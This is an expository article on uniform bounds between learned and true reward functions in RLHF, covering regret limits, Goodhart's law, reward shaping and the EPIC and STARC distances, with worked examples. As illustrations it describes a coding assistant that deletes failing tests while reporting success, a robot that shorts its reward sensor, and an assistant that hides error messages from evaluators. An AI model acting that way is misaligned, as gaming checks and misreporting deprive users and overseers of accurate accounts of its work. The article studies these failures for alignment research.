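# Uniform bounds on the error of a learned reward function

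## What a uniform bound on reward error says

A reward function assigns a number to something an AI system might do, such as an answer, a move, or a whole record of its actions and their consequences. Higher numbers mean better results. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act in ways that earn a high reward. Developers of large language models commonly use a version of this, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), after initial training on text.

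In RLHF, developers would like to maximise the function that gives the real value of each answer, but nobody can write that function down or consult it at will. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard approach, which assumes that an unknown function, the true reward r*, underlies people's preferences. Developers train a second function, the learned reward r̂ (read "r-hat"), on a dataset of human comparisons and maximise it instead of r*.

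When a proof checker or a suite of software tests can verify outputs, a developer can score them with the true reward instead of a learned one. Sriraman and Block (2026) note in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that most real uses allow no such verification. A model also produces an enormous number of responses during optimisation, and Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that collecting human feedback on them in real time would cost too much. The learned reward therefore has to extrapolate from the cases that people did judge.

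A uniform bound is the assumption that the learned reward r̂ and the true reward r* differ by at most some number δ on every possible input, including inputs unlike any in the training data.

### Three answers to one question

Take a question with three possible answers, A, B and C, and suppose for once that both rewards are in plain view.

| Answer | True reward r* | Learned reward r̂ | Error e = r̂ − r* |
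|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.62 | −0.08 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.71 | +0.06 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.25 | +0.05 |

The last column gives the values of the error function, e. It is positive where the learned reward is too high and negative where it is too low. Its largest absolute value is 0.08, at A, so the smallest uniform bound for this question is δ = 0.08.

A policy, such as a language model, is a rule that gives the probability of each answer to each question. A policy's expected reward is the average reward of its answers, weighted by their probabilities. A policy that answers A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20% has an expected true reward of 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.585. Its expected learned reward is 0.573.

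Regret is the expected true reward of the best available policy minus that of the policy chosen. The best policy for this question always answers A and earns 0.70, so the mixed policy has a regret of 0.115. A developer who sees only the learned column would always answer B, because 0.71 beats 0.62, and would incur a regret of 0.05. (A uniform bound caps the regret of that kind of choice at 2δ, which is 0.16 for these answers.)

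Definitions of regret vary somewhat between papers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) compares the chosen response with a comparator policy, which has a high reward but need not be the best policy. Sriraman and Block replace expected reward with a win rate, the share of cases in which a policy's answer has a higher true reward than a rival's, with ties counting as half. Regret in expected reward against the best available policy is at least as large as regret against any other comparator, so an upper bound on the first also holds for the second, but no such conversion exists for win rates.

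### The definition

Let Σ be a finite alphabet, such as the tokens (words and word fragments) that a language model reads and writes, and let Σ* be the set of all finite sequences over it. The learned reward satisfies a uniform bound when

there is one number δ such that |r̂(s) − r*(s)| ≤ δ for every s in Σ*.

Equivalently, δ is at least the supremum of |r̂(s) − r*(s)| over all s in Σ*. The supremum of a set of numbers is its least upper bound, the smallest number that no member exceeds. Unlike a maximum, it doesn't have to be a member of the set. If the error on a sequence of n tokens were 0.08 × (1 − 1/n), the error would approach 0.08 as n grew without reaching it, and the supremum would be 0.08. If the error were 0.001 × n, every sequence would have a finite error, but no δ would exist because a long enough sequence would exceed any proposed bound.

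If output length is capped, some finite δ always bounds the reward error. Razin and colleagues fix a maximum length L and pad shorter outputs up to it, which makes the set of outputs finite and the supremum an ordinary maximum. But the set can still be far too large to check exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and responses of 100 tokens, there are about 10^470 sequences, and the bound must hold for every one.

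### The order of the quantifiers

The definition requires one number that bounds the error on every sequence. If the number could depend on the sequence, any two functions with finite values would satisfy the definition.

Bounds that differ from input to input are useful only if someone knows them. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that a reward model should give a probability distribution over rewards for each prompt and response, instead of a single score, so that training can give lower rewards to responses the model is uncertain about. For the three answers above, the errors have sizes 0.08, 0.06 and 0.05. A uniform bound keeps only the largest size, 0.08, without identifying which answer it belongs to.

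A small average error is a much weaker condition than a uniform bound. Huang and colleagues measure a reward model by its expected squared error on responses from a reference policy, the model from which optimisation starts. If the reference policy gives A, B and C equally often, the expected squared error is (0.0064 + 0.0036 + 0.0025) / 3, or about 0.0042, and its square root is about 0.065. Sriraman and Block instead measure how often the two rewards disagree about which of two answers drawn from the reference policy is better. The learned reward wrongly puts B above A and gets every comparison with C right, so it disagrees with the true reward on two of the nine ordered pairs, an error of 0.22. A uniform bound of δ guarantees an expected squared error of at most δ² under every distribution of inputs. A small average error gives no comparable uniform bound, because an answer with a tiny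 probability can have a huge error and hardly change the average.

Probability can also enter through the training data. The data are a random sample, and an unlucky sample yields a bad learned function, so a theorem about learning usually holds with some stated probability, say at least 95%. The strength of the guarantee depends on whether that probability applies to all cases at once or to one new case. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound of the first kind for an agent's model of how its environment changes from one state to the next. The method samples every pair of state and action n times and derives a radius within which the sampled frequencies lie close to the true transition probabilities for all pairs at once, with probability at least 1 − α. For 10 states, 40 pairs, 1,000 samples of each pair and α = 0.05, the formula gives a radius of about 0.087 in total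 variation, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event. Unless the sample is an unlucky one, the bound holds for every pair without exception. It covers transitions only, and the rewards in that construction are known. *Dual-Frontier* also contains a calibration rule with a weaker guarantee, which is that for a fresh comparison between two policies, the error exceeds its allowance with probability at most α. A minority of comparisons can therefore have errors of any size, and a search for promising comparisons may land on them more often than α.

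Some learning results bound an average for all policies simultaneously. *Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (2023) bounds the error in a policy's total reward by the expected reward errors along that policy's own path. It includes statements that, with probability at least 1 − δ, hold for every policy at once. Here δ is the probability that the statement fails, which is separate from the size of the error, often written ε.

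A bound that holds only on the inputs one policy reaches is even weaker. *RLAF* (2025), on reinforcement learning from automaton feedback, assumes that learned and true reward differ by at most ε_r, with high probability, on the trajectories that the chosen policy visits, and adds a separate allowance for rare outliers. Its proof must also relate the two rewards on the trajectories of the policy it compares against, which may be quite different. A uniform bound covers both sets of trajectories, even when they are unknown.

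### What counts as an input

The sequence s can stand for several things, and the same δ means something different for each.

A language model's reward function usually scores a prompt together with a response. Wang and colleagues use a variant of the uniform bound for this case. For each prompt, they put the rewards of all possible responses into a vector and consider every reward vector within distance δ of the learned one, with the same δ for every prompt. Their distance is an ℓp norm, where p determines how errors on different responses combine. With p = ∞, the distance is the largest single error, which gives the uniform bound. With p = 1, which their algorithm uses, it is the sum of the absolute errors. For the three answers above, the largest error is 0.08 and the sum is 0.19. A limit on the sum is therefore a stronger assumption than the same limit on each error separately. If δ were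 0.08 under p = 1, the error on A alone would reach the limit, and B and C would have to be exactly right. In that paper, the developer chooses δ, rather than measuring it, to set how large an error to hedge against.

For an agent that acts over time, the reward function needs a longer input. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, model an agent that at each step takes an action from a finite set and receives a perception from another finite set. A history is the sequence of these pairs so far. They define the error ε of a utility function as the supremum of its absolute difference from the correct one over all times and all histories, including histories the agent would never bring about. A bound δ can be larger than this supremum, so 0.10 would be a valid but slightly loose δ for the three answers. They compare the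 utility the agent collects at a single step, so the same error can recur at the next step.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025), a study of AI systems that accept correction and shutdown, also uses histories. A history there is one round of a game between an assistant and a human, consisting of the hidden state of the world, what each player observes, the assistant's message and both players' moves. The theorem on learned utilities in this one-round game assumes that the largest error over all such histories is at most ε_model. The abstract describes the theorem for many rounds in terms of mean-squared error, and a bound on that requires less of the learned function than a bound on the largest error.

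The shortest common input to a reward function is a state and an action. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that the reward at each step depends only on the current state and action, so the bound becomes |r̂(s, a) − r*(s, a)| ≤ δ for all states s and actions a. Zhu and colleagues state a reward bound of this form and a separate bound for transitions. With 10 states and 4 actions, the reward bound amounts to 40 inequalities, few enough to check by hand if the true reward were available.

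At the other extreme, a reward function may depend only on the final outcome, such as whether a game ended in a win. All histories with the same ending then get the same score, so the bound only has to hold for each possible ending. With a δ of 0.08, an episode's total reward can be off by at most 0.08, whereas the same δ on each step of a hundred-step episode allows a total error of up to 8.

### Bounded rewards and finite averages

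Papers on learned rewards often assume that rewards are "bounded", meaning that their values lie in a fixed range: 0 to 1 for Tětek and colleagues, −1 to 1 for Razin and colleagues, and 0 to some R_max for Huang and colleagues. This is easy to confuse with a uniform bound on the error. If the true and learned rewards both lie between 0 and 1, their difference cannot exceed 1, which gives a uniform bound of δ = 1. That bound is useless because it allows the learned reward to give the worst answer a 1 and the best answer a 0. The range still helps in judging the size of δ, since an error of 0.08 is modest when rewards run from 0 to 1 and trivial when they run from 0 to 100.

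The assumption of "bounded estimation error" in Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, is also something else. It requires a particular average of the squared error to be finite:

ε_β = (1/β) × log E[exp(β × e²)],

where E is the average over responses from the reference policy and β is a positive number that sets how heavily large errors count. As β goes to 0 the expression becomes the mean squared error, and as β grows without limit it becomes the square of the supremum. For the three answers, equally likely, it rises from 0.0042 near β = 0 to 0.0054 at β = 1,000 and towards 0.0064, which is 0.08². So the formula joins average error and uniform bound by a continuous path, and one can ask of any result how far along the path it needs to go. Finiteness alone asks for very little. Aminian and colleagues also assume that rewards lie between 0 and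 R_max, and from that it already follows that ε_β is at most R_max².

### Why the bound has to cover every input

In ordinary prediction, the inputs don't depend on the model's output. If a model that estimates house prices is badly wrong about one house in a million, the damage is about that rare. But a system that uses a learned reward searches for inputs with a high r̂. Since r̂ = r* + e, an input can score highly because it is good or because it has a large positive error, and the search doesn't distinguish between the two. Wang and colleagues call the resulting error decision-dependent because optimisation changes which responses occur, and therefore where the reward model must extrapolate.

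The example can be extended with a fourth answer, D, which has a true reward of 0.05 and a learned reward of 0.95. The reference policy produces D once in a million times, so adding it raises the expected squared error under that policy only from 0.0041667 to 0.0041675. The smallest valid δ for the uniform bound, however, rises to 0.90. The effect of D on regret depends on how widely a developer searches. Best-of-N sampling, the method that Huang and colleagues study, draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest learned reward. With N = 10, D almost never appears among the draws. With N = 1,000,000, it appears at least once with a probability of 63%, and the method then returns it, for a regret of 0.65. A procedure that could search all four answers directly for the highest learned reward would return D every time.

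## What the bound presupposes about the true reward

The difference between the learned and the true reward is defined only if the true reward exists as a single function of the input and the two rewards share a unit and a zero point. The input must also contain everything the true reward depends on. In practice, learned rewards fall short of all these conditions to some degree. This sometimes makes δ large without causing harm, and sometimes keeps δ large however much data the developer collects.

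### One function for many users

In the example of the three answers, everyone agreed that A was worth 0.70, but real users disagree about how good an answer is. Wang and colleagues give each user a separate latent reward for every prompt and response, and define the true reward r* as the mean over the population of users. A policy's expected reward is linear in the reward function, so averaging its score over all users gives the same number as scoring it once with r*. The same step simplifies their method of hedging against reward errors, because a limit on how far the distribution of users' rewards may lie from the learned reward becomes an equal limit on how far the mean may lie from it.

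If the true reward is the mean of users' rewards, a small δ guarantees that the learned reward is close to that mean, which may not match any user's view. If half the users value an answer at 1 and the other half at 0, a learned reward of 0.5 has no error relative to the mean but is off by 0.5 for every user. Taking the mean also requires everyone's rewards to be in the same unit. Multiplying one user's rewards by ten gives that user ten times the weight, even though their ranking of the answers stays the same.

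Rankings alone may not yield a true reward. Suppose one user ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No assignment of rewards to the three answers can match all of those majorities. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, avoid this problem by assuming a single evaluator with a fixed reward function. They think this is reasonable when a written policy or constitution guides the evaluators' choices.

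### A common scale

Multiplying both the true and learned rewards by ten raises δ for the three answers from 0.08 to 0.80 without changing any decision. So δ is meaningful only relative to the range of rewards or to stakes that someone can judge directly, such as money. The true rewards of A, B and C span 0.50 before the scaling and 5.0 after it, and δ is 16% of the span in both cases.

Rescaling only one of the two rewards makes the largest error a poor guide to how well the learned reward ranks policies. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, point out that a reward and any positive multiple of it order all policies identically, however far apart the two functions are, and that a very small reward is close to its negative even though the two order all policies in opposite ways. They make the point about Euclidean distance, but it also holds for the largest error.

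If the learned reward for the three answers were exactly double the true one (1.40, 1.30 and 0.40), the largest error would be 0.70, but a developer who maximised the learned reward would still choose A. If the true rewards were instead divided by 100 (0.007, 0.0065 and 0.002) and the learned reward were their negative, the largest error would be only 0.014, but the developer would choose C, the worst answer. The regret of 0.005 would still be within the guaranteed limit of 2δ, but it would also be the largest regret possible. Skalse and colleagues therefore measure regret relative to the gap between the best and the worst that any policy can achieve.

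### A common zero

The human comparisons that a reward function learns from don't reveal where zero is. The standard way to turn them into numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers response i to response j as

P(i over j) = exp(r_i) / (exp(r_i) + exp(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j))).

With the true rewards above, people would prefer A to B 51% of the time and A to C 62% of the time. The formula uses only the difference r_i − r_j, so adding 100 to every reward doesn't change the percentages. Comparisons therefore identify only differences in reward, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains. Developers either adopt a convention, such as an average reward of zero, or use the learned reward only to compare responses.

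The unit also depends on how randomly people choose. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% preference only if their choices are as random as the formula assumes. Lang and colleagues multiply the difference by a number β, which measures how consistently people choose. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the data can determine the scale of the rewards only if β is known.

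Each prompt has its own missing zero. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning the strength of preferences, states that comparisons support conclusions only about items linked by a chain of comparisons. In RLHF, people normally compare two responses to the same prompt, so no chain links one prompt to another. A neural network still assigns some offset to each prompt because it shares its parameters across prompts, but the comparisons can't show whether those offsets are right.

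The bound should therefore allow a free constant b(x) for each prompt x:

|r̂(x, y) − r*(x, y) − b(x)| ≤ δ for every prompt x and response y.

For a single prompt, the error width M is the largest error, e_max, minus the smallest, e_min. The smallest δ that any constant b can achieve is M/2. After subtracting b, the errors run from e_min − b to e_max − b, so δ must be at least e_max − b and at least b − e_min. These two numbers add up to M whatever b is, so at least one of them is M/2 or more. Setting b halfway between e_max and e_min makes both equal to M/2. If there are infinitely many responses, the supremum and infimum replace the largest and smallest error.

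The errors on the three answers run from −0.08 to +0.06, a width of 0.14. Subtracting the best constant, −0.01, leaves errors of −0.07, +0.07 and +0.06, so the bound is 0.07. Adding the rare answer D, which has an error of +0.90, raises the width to 0.98 and the bound to 0.49. With many prompts, each prompt has its own best constant, and δ is half the largest width on any prompt.

The constants are harmless only when the system chooses among responses to the same prompt. If it used the learned reward to decide which of two questions to answer, or passed every answer scoring below 0.5 to a person, an offset that differed between prompts would change its decisions. The uncorrected bound is the relevant one in those cases.

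Disagreement between users causes an error that adding a constant cannot remove. Suppose A's reward is 5 higher than B's for 30% of users and 1 lower for the other 70%. A's mean reward is then 0.8 higher than B's. Under Bradley–Terry, the first group prefers A 99.3% of the time and the second 26.9%, so A is preferred 48.6% of the time overall. A single reward function fitted to unlimited data from this population would put B ahead of A by about 0.055. Its error width would be at least 0.855 and δ at least 0.43, even though every user follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

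### Large errors that change no decision

When an agent acts over many steps, people can compare whole trajectories, which are records of what the agent did and where it ended up. A trajectory's return is the sum of its rewards, often with later rewards discounted. Lang and colleagues restate a result showing that comparisons of every pair of possible trajectories would determine the returns up to one constant. The reward at each step would still be undetermined.

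Suppose an agent can reach an exit through a left room or a right room. Someone changes the reward by adding 100 when the agent enters the left room and subtracting 100 when it leaves that room.

| Route | True rewards | Return | Altered rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the left room | 1, then 2 | 3 | 101, then −98 | 3 |
| Through the right room | 2, then 0 | 2 | 2, then 0 | 2 |

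Step by step, the altered reward is off by as much as 100, so the uniform bound on the reward for each step is 100. Yet both returns are exactly right, and an agent that maximises its return goes left under either reward. (An agent that looked only one step ahead would go right under the true reward and left under the altered one.)

This is an example of potential-based shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced in 1999. It gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount applied to each later step. In the example, γ is 1, and the potential is 100 in the left room and 0 elsewhere. If γ were 0.9, the bonus on entry would be 90 and the deduction on exit still 100, but the deduction would come a step later and so count for 90. Along any path, the potentials cancel except at the two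 ends. The starting state is the same for every policy, so its potential affects them all equally. A terminal state needs a potential of 0, because otherwise an agent that ended its episode in the left room would keep the 100.

Shaping preserves the best policies no matter what the agent's actions lead to. Any other fixed addition to the reward changes the set of best policies completely for some reward and some environment. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) take this converse from Ng, Harada and Russell in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

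*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) gives a general test for when such ambiguity matters. Many reward functions may fit the same data perfectly, and the ambiguity is harmless for a given use if they all lead to the same result. Perfect comparisons of trajectories leave the step rewards ambiguous but still determine which policies are best, so this ambiguity is harmless for choosing a policy.

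A small uniform distance is therefore sufficient for small regret, but not necessary. A developer who found an error of 100 on one step would need to know whether a later step cancels it before concluding anything about the agent's behaviour.

### Distances that ignore harmless differences

Gleave and colleagues designed a distance between rewards that shaping and rescaling leave unchanged. They call it EPIC, for Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, and compute it in two stages. They first replace each reward by a standard version of itself:

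C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)].

Here S and S′ are states and A is an action, all drawn independently at random. If shaping raises the potential of s, the first term on the right falls and the average of −R(s, A, S′) rises by the same amount. The other terms cancel the potential of s′ and any constant. The second stage computes the correlation ρ between the two standard versions over a chosen distribution of transitions and converts it into a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), which runs from 0 to 1. Changing the scale of either reward does not change ρ, so it does not change the distance.

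The regret of the policy that is best for the learned reward is then at most

16 × K × ‖r*‖ × D / (1 − γ),

where D is the EPIC distance, ‖r*‖ is the Euclidean size of the true reward, and K measures how well the chosen distribution covers the transitions that the two best policies actually make. For 10 states, 4 actions and uniform coverage, K can be as high as 400. With γ = 0.9, the multiplier in front of ‖r*‖ × D is then 64,000, so the result is informative only if D is well below 0.01.

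Sampling S and S′ independently also produces transitions that never happen, such as a jump between distant rooms. In *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) object that EPIC therefore evaluates a learned reward outside the reward's training distribution, where its values are inaccurate. Their alternative uses the environment's actual transitions, but they prove no regret bound for it.

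Skalse, Motwani and colleagues make a different objection, that EPIC's regret bound is proportional to ‖r*‖, which shaping can inflate without limit. In the example of the two rooms, the altered reward contains numbers around 100, while the better route beats the worse by only 1. Taking the worse route loses everything at stake, but a loss of 1 looks negligible next to 100. For their own family of distances, STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), they measure regret against the gap between the best and worst policies instead.

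A STARC distance first removes shaping. One way to do this is to pick any fixed policy, let V(s) be its expected future reward from state s, and replace the reward for each move by the average of R − V(s) + γV(s′) over the states the action may lead to. In the two rooms, suppose the policy goes left or right with equal probability and there is no discounting. Its expected future reward is 2.5 at the start, 2 in the left room and 0 in the right room. The reward for entering the left room becomes 1 − 2.5 + 2 = 0.5, the reward for entering the right room becomes 2 − 2.5 + 0 = −0.5, and the rewards for both moves to the exit become 0. Under the altered reward, the expected future reward in the left room is −98, so the reward for entering that room becomes 101 − 2.5 − 98, which is also 0.5. The other three values agree as well, and they preserve only the fact that going left is better than going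 right by 1.

Averaging over the possible next states removes another harmless difference. If an action leads to one of two states with equal probability, rewards of 10 in one and −10 in the other have the same expected value as a reward of 0 in both. The STARC calculation then divides each standardised reward by its size, which removes differences in scale, and measures the distance between the results.

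For a single choice among answers, the analogous distance is calculated by subtracting each reward's mean, dividing by its length as a vector, and taking half the Euclidean distance between the results. The learned reward for A, B and C is then about 0.14 from the true one. This number is close to the error width only by coincidence. The doubled reward from earlier is at distance 0, and the tiny reversed one is at distance 1. These values fit the interpretation in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), where a distance near 0 means that two rewards put policies in nearly the same order, and a distance near 1 means nearly the opposite order. The paper also associates unrelated rewards with a distance of about 0.5, which looks like a slip if the distance is Euclidean, since half the distance between perpendicular unit vectors is 0.71.

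Skalse, Motwani and colleagues prove two bounds for any STARC distance d in a finite environment. Write J(π) for the expected true return of policy π. There is a constant U such that, whenever the learned reward ranks policy π₂ at least as high as π₁,

J(π₁) − J(π₂) ≤ U × (max J − min J) × d.

There is also a positive constant L such that, for some pair of policies ranked in this way by the learned reward, the loss is at least L × (max J − min J) × d. The constants depend on the environment and the chosen distance but not on the two rewards. The worst such loss is therefore a small fraction of max J − min J if and only if d is small. Any two distances that satisfy both the upper and lower bounds agree up to constant factors.

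The necessity result applies to every pair of policies, which is a stricter standard than getting the best policy right. Gleave and colleagues describe a user who prefers state A to B and B to C, and an agent that learns to rank C above B but still ranks A first. The agent goes to A and has no regret. If A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the user's least favourite. Whether the wrong order of B and C counts as an error depends on whether the environment might change.

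Skalse, Motwani and colleagues compared 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and 4 actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that used the same norms. Larger environments require estimates from samples, and these can be poor. In a simulated robot-arm task, the researchers estimated a distance of about 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, when the correct value was 0 on a scale from 0 to 2. The estimates still ranked the test rewards in the expected order. Calculating any of these distances also requires the true reward, which mostly limits their use to benchmarks.

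### An input that carries what matters

An AI coding assistant reports that all tests pass. In one case it fixed the program, and the true reward is 0.9. In another it deleted the failing tests, and the true reward is 0.1. A learned reward that depends only on the report must give both cases the same score. A score of 0.5 is off by 0.4 in each case, and any other score is off by more in one of them.

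Suppose two states of the world with true values v₁ and v₂ produce the same input sequence, and the learned reward gives that sequence the score c. By the triangle inequality, |c − v₁| + |c − v₂| ≥ |v₁ − v₂|, so at least one of the errors is |v₁ − v₂|/2 or more. A larger model or more training data cannot reduce this minimum. Subtracting a constant for the prompt doesn't help either, because it shifts the score equally in both cases.

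The true reward in this example is not strictly a function of the sequence. One could make it a function by defining r*(s) as the expected value given s. If 5% of such reports came from deleted tests, the report would be worth 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86. But training the assistant to produce such reports may change how often it deletes tests, and if the share rose to 50%, the same report would be worth 0.50. Averaging over users, as Wang and colleagues do, is safer in this respect because a change of policy doesn't by itself change who the users are.

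In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) study agents whose observed reward may differ from the true reward. In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading. If rewards range from 0 to 1, the sensor reads 1 while the true reward may be 0, so the error can span the whole range. The researchers considered assuming a uniform bound, with observed and true reward differing by at most some ε, but decided against it because all their introductory examples violate it.

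They also prove that without some restriction on the errors, no policy can do well in every case. For any world with true values v, there is another with true values 1 − v and a different pattern of corruption that produces the same observations. The agent behaves identically in both, and over t steps its true returns in the two worlds add up to t. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst policy. In the robot's case, either the shower reading or the reading for useful work is false, and the robot can't tell which from the readings alone.

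They instead limit the number of corrupt states and allow errors of any size there. This is still not enough to guarantee low regret for an agent that sees only the reward of its current state. They construct environments in which the regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. For ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. An agent that treats the observed reward merely as evidence about the true one does no better.

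A richer input helps. If the agent can learn about the shower while standing somewhere else, not all of its evidence about the shower comes from the broken sensor there. When at most q states are corrupt, a majority vote among observations of a state from more than 2q places gives its true reward, so three places are enough if one state is corrupt. One observation from a place known to be safe is also enough. This works only for faults that depend on where the agent is. If a supervisor misjudged showers from everywhere, the majority vote would be wrong.

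Human evaluators can also miss information, even if the reward model receives all of it. Lang and colleagues model an evaluator who sees only part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and compares trajectories by their expected return under that belief. In their example, an assistant installs graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package for computing on graphics cards. It can redirect error messages so that the user never sees them. A log that doesn't mention CUDA may mean that the assistant skipped the installation or that it failed and hid the errors. If the evaluator thinks hidden errors are unlikely enough, standard RLHF rewards the assistant for hiding them.

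When each trajectory determines what the evaluator sees, standard RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the return as it appears to the evaluator, up to a constant. Two trajectories that look the same get the same learned return, so the error on at least one of them is at least half the difference between their true returns, no matter how much of the trajectory the reward model takes as input. Lang and colleagues compare a policy that maximizes this apparent return but not the true return with one that maximizes the true return but not the apparent return. They prove that, relative to the second policy, the first must do at least one of the following: make the evaluator overestimate its results more, or sacrifice true value to reduce underestimation, for instance by filling the log with details the user would rather not read.

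A developer who knew exactly what evaluators believe could correct for those beliefs, though not always completely. Suppose an evaluator sees a log of a successful installation and thinks it equally likely that the assistant left error messages visible, for a true return of 6, or suppressed them, for a true return of 4. The evaluator's choices reflect only the average, 5. Returns of −90 and 100 would produce the same choices because they have the same average, but a developer who inferred them would conclude that suppressing messages is by far the best policy. The CUDA example has this kind of ambiguity, so even perfect data there do not guarantee any finite δ. Unlike shaping, which changes the return only by a constant, this ambiguity can change which policy is best.

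In their other example, about installing the Python package NumPy, the ambiguity vanishes because few returns both fit the feedback and can be written as a sum of rewards for individual states. Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs led to the best policy in three of four simulated tests, while standard RLHF found it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, since ambiguity remained in that test. They also prove that when no ambiguity remains, a small enough mistake about the beliefs causes only a small error in the learned return. However, people don't form beliefs about the entire state of a complex environment, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what evaluators expect about the features that affect the reward.

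## What the bound guarantees for a single choice

Suppose the learned and true rewards have the same scale and zero point, and differ by at most δ on every option. If a developer picks the option with the highest learned reward, its true reward is at most 2δ below the highest true reward available, however many options there are.

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimise it. In *Bounding Goodhart's Law*, Langlois (2018) asked whether optimising a policy for a slightly wrong reward function could therefore lead to arbitrarily bad behaviour, and proved that it can't if the error is small on every input.

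### Why the loss is at most 2δ

Call the option with the highest true reward a* and the option with the highest learned reward â. Adding and subtracting the learned reward of each splits the regret into three parts:

r*(a*) − r*(â) = [r*(a*) − r̂(a*)] + [r̂(a*) − r̂(â)] + [r̂(â) − r*(â)].

For the three answers, a* is A and â is B.

| Part of the regret | Limit | Value for the three answers |
|---|---|---|
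| True minus learned reward of a* | δ | 0.70 − 0.62 = 0.08 |
| Learned reward of a* minus that of â | 0 | 0.62 − 0.71 = −0.09 |
| Learned minus true reward of â | δ | 0.71 − 0.65 = 0.06 |
| Total | 2δ = 0.16 | 0.05 |

The uniform bound limits the errors on a* and â to δ each. The middle part can't be positive, because no option has a higher learned reward than â. In the example, the two errors add up to 0.14, but B's lead of 0.09 under the learned reward cancels most of that.

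### When the search falls short of the maximum

Real optimisers rarely find the exact maximum. If the learned reward of the chosen option is within η of the highest available, the middle part is at most η, so the regret is at most 2δ + η. Zhu and colleagues prove a version of this bound for agents that plan with a learned model of the world. Langlois bounds each of the three parts by ε, which gives a total of 3ε.

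Statisticians knew the argument long before anyone applied it to learned rewards. In *Stable Decision Problems*, Kadane and Chuang (1976) studied whether people who state their loss function (the negative of a reward) only approximately can still avoid much worse decisions. They showed that if a stated loss is within ε of the true loss everywhere, a decision within ε of the best for the stated loss is within 3ε of the best for the true loss.

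The guarantee depends on η being small. Zhu and colleagues describe an agent with three actions, whose true rewards are 0, 0 and c. Its learned reward is correct except that it gives the first action a tiny positive reward. The agent takes the third action unless the first has a positive learned reward, in which case it takes the second. The tiny error therefore reduces the true reward it gets by c. The theorem still holds, because the agent chooses an action with a learned reward of 0 over one with a learned reward of c, so η is c.

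A larger η raises the guaranteed limit, but stopping short of the maximum can lower the regret itself. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives an example with five possible outputs:

| Output | True reward | Learned reward | Probability under the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| b | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.300 |
| c | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.160 |
| d | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.035 |
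| e | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.005 |

As best-of-N sampling draws more outputs, the expected true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68, then falls towards 0.10 as the sampling increasingly selects output e. A perfect maximiser returns e and has a regret of 0.80. Here δ is 0.90, so the theorem limits the regret to 1.80. This bound rules out no output, since even the worst is only 0.90 below the best.

### The error width gives a tighter limit

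The two errors in the proof pull in opposite directions. Writing them with the error function e = r̂ − r* gives an exact formula:

regret = e(â) − e(a*) − [r̂(â) − r̂(a*)].

The difference e(â) − e(a*) can't exceed the error width M. The bracket is never negative for an exact maximiser, so the regret is at most M. For the three answers, this bound lowers the limit from 0.16 to 0.14.

The improvement is greatest when most of the error is a constant offset. Wahi considers a learned reward equal to the true reward plus a constant c. If c is 5, the bound 2δ is 10, but the error width and the regret are both 0. With many prompts, the expected regret is at most the average of the widths on the individual prompts.

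No general theorem can replace 2δ with a smaller bound. Zhu and colleagues give an example with two actions whose true rewards are 2δ and 0. The learned reward is δ for both, so each error has size δ. The agent breaks the tie in favour of the worse action and loses 2δ, or 0.16 when δ = 0.08. The loss can be nearly as large without a tie. If the true rewards are 0.159 and 0.001 and the learned rewards are 0.079 and 0.081, both errors still have size 0.08, and the agent loses 0.158 by choosing the action with the higher learned reward.

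### Policies and lotteries

A policy that chooses at random has an expected learned reward Ĵ(π) and an expected true reward J(π). The difference between them is the average of the error function, weighted by the policy's probabilities, and an average can't be larger than the largest value that goes into it:

|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| = |E[e]| ≤ E[|e|] ≤ δ.

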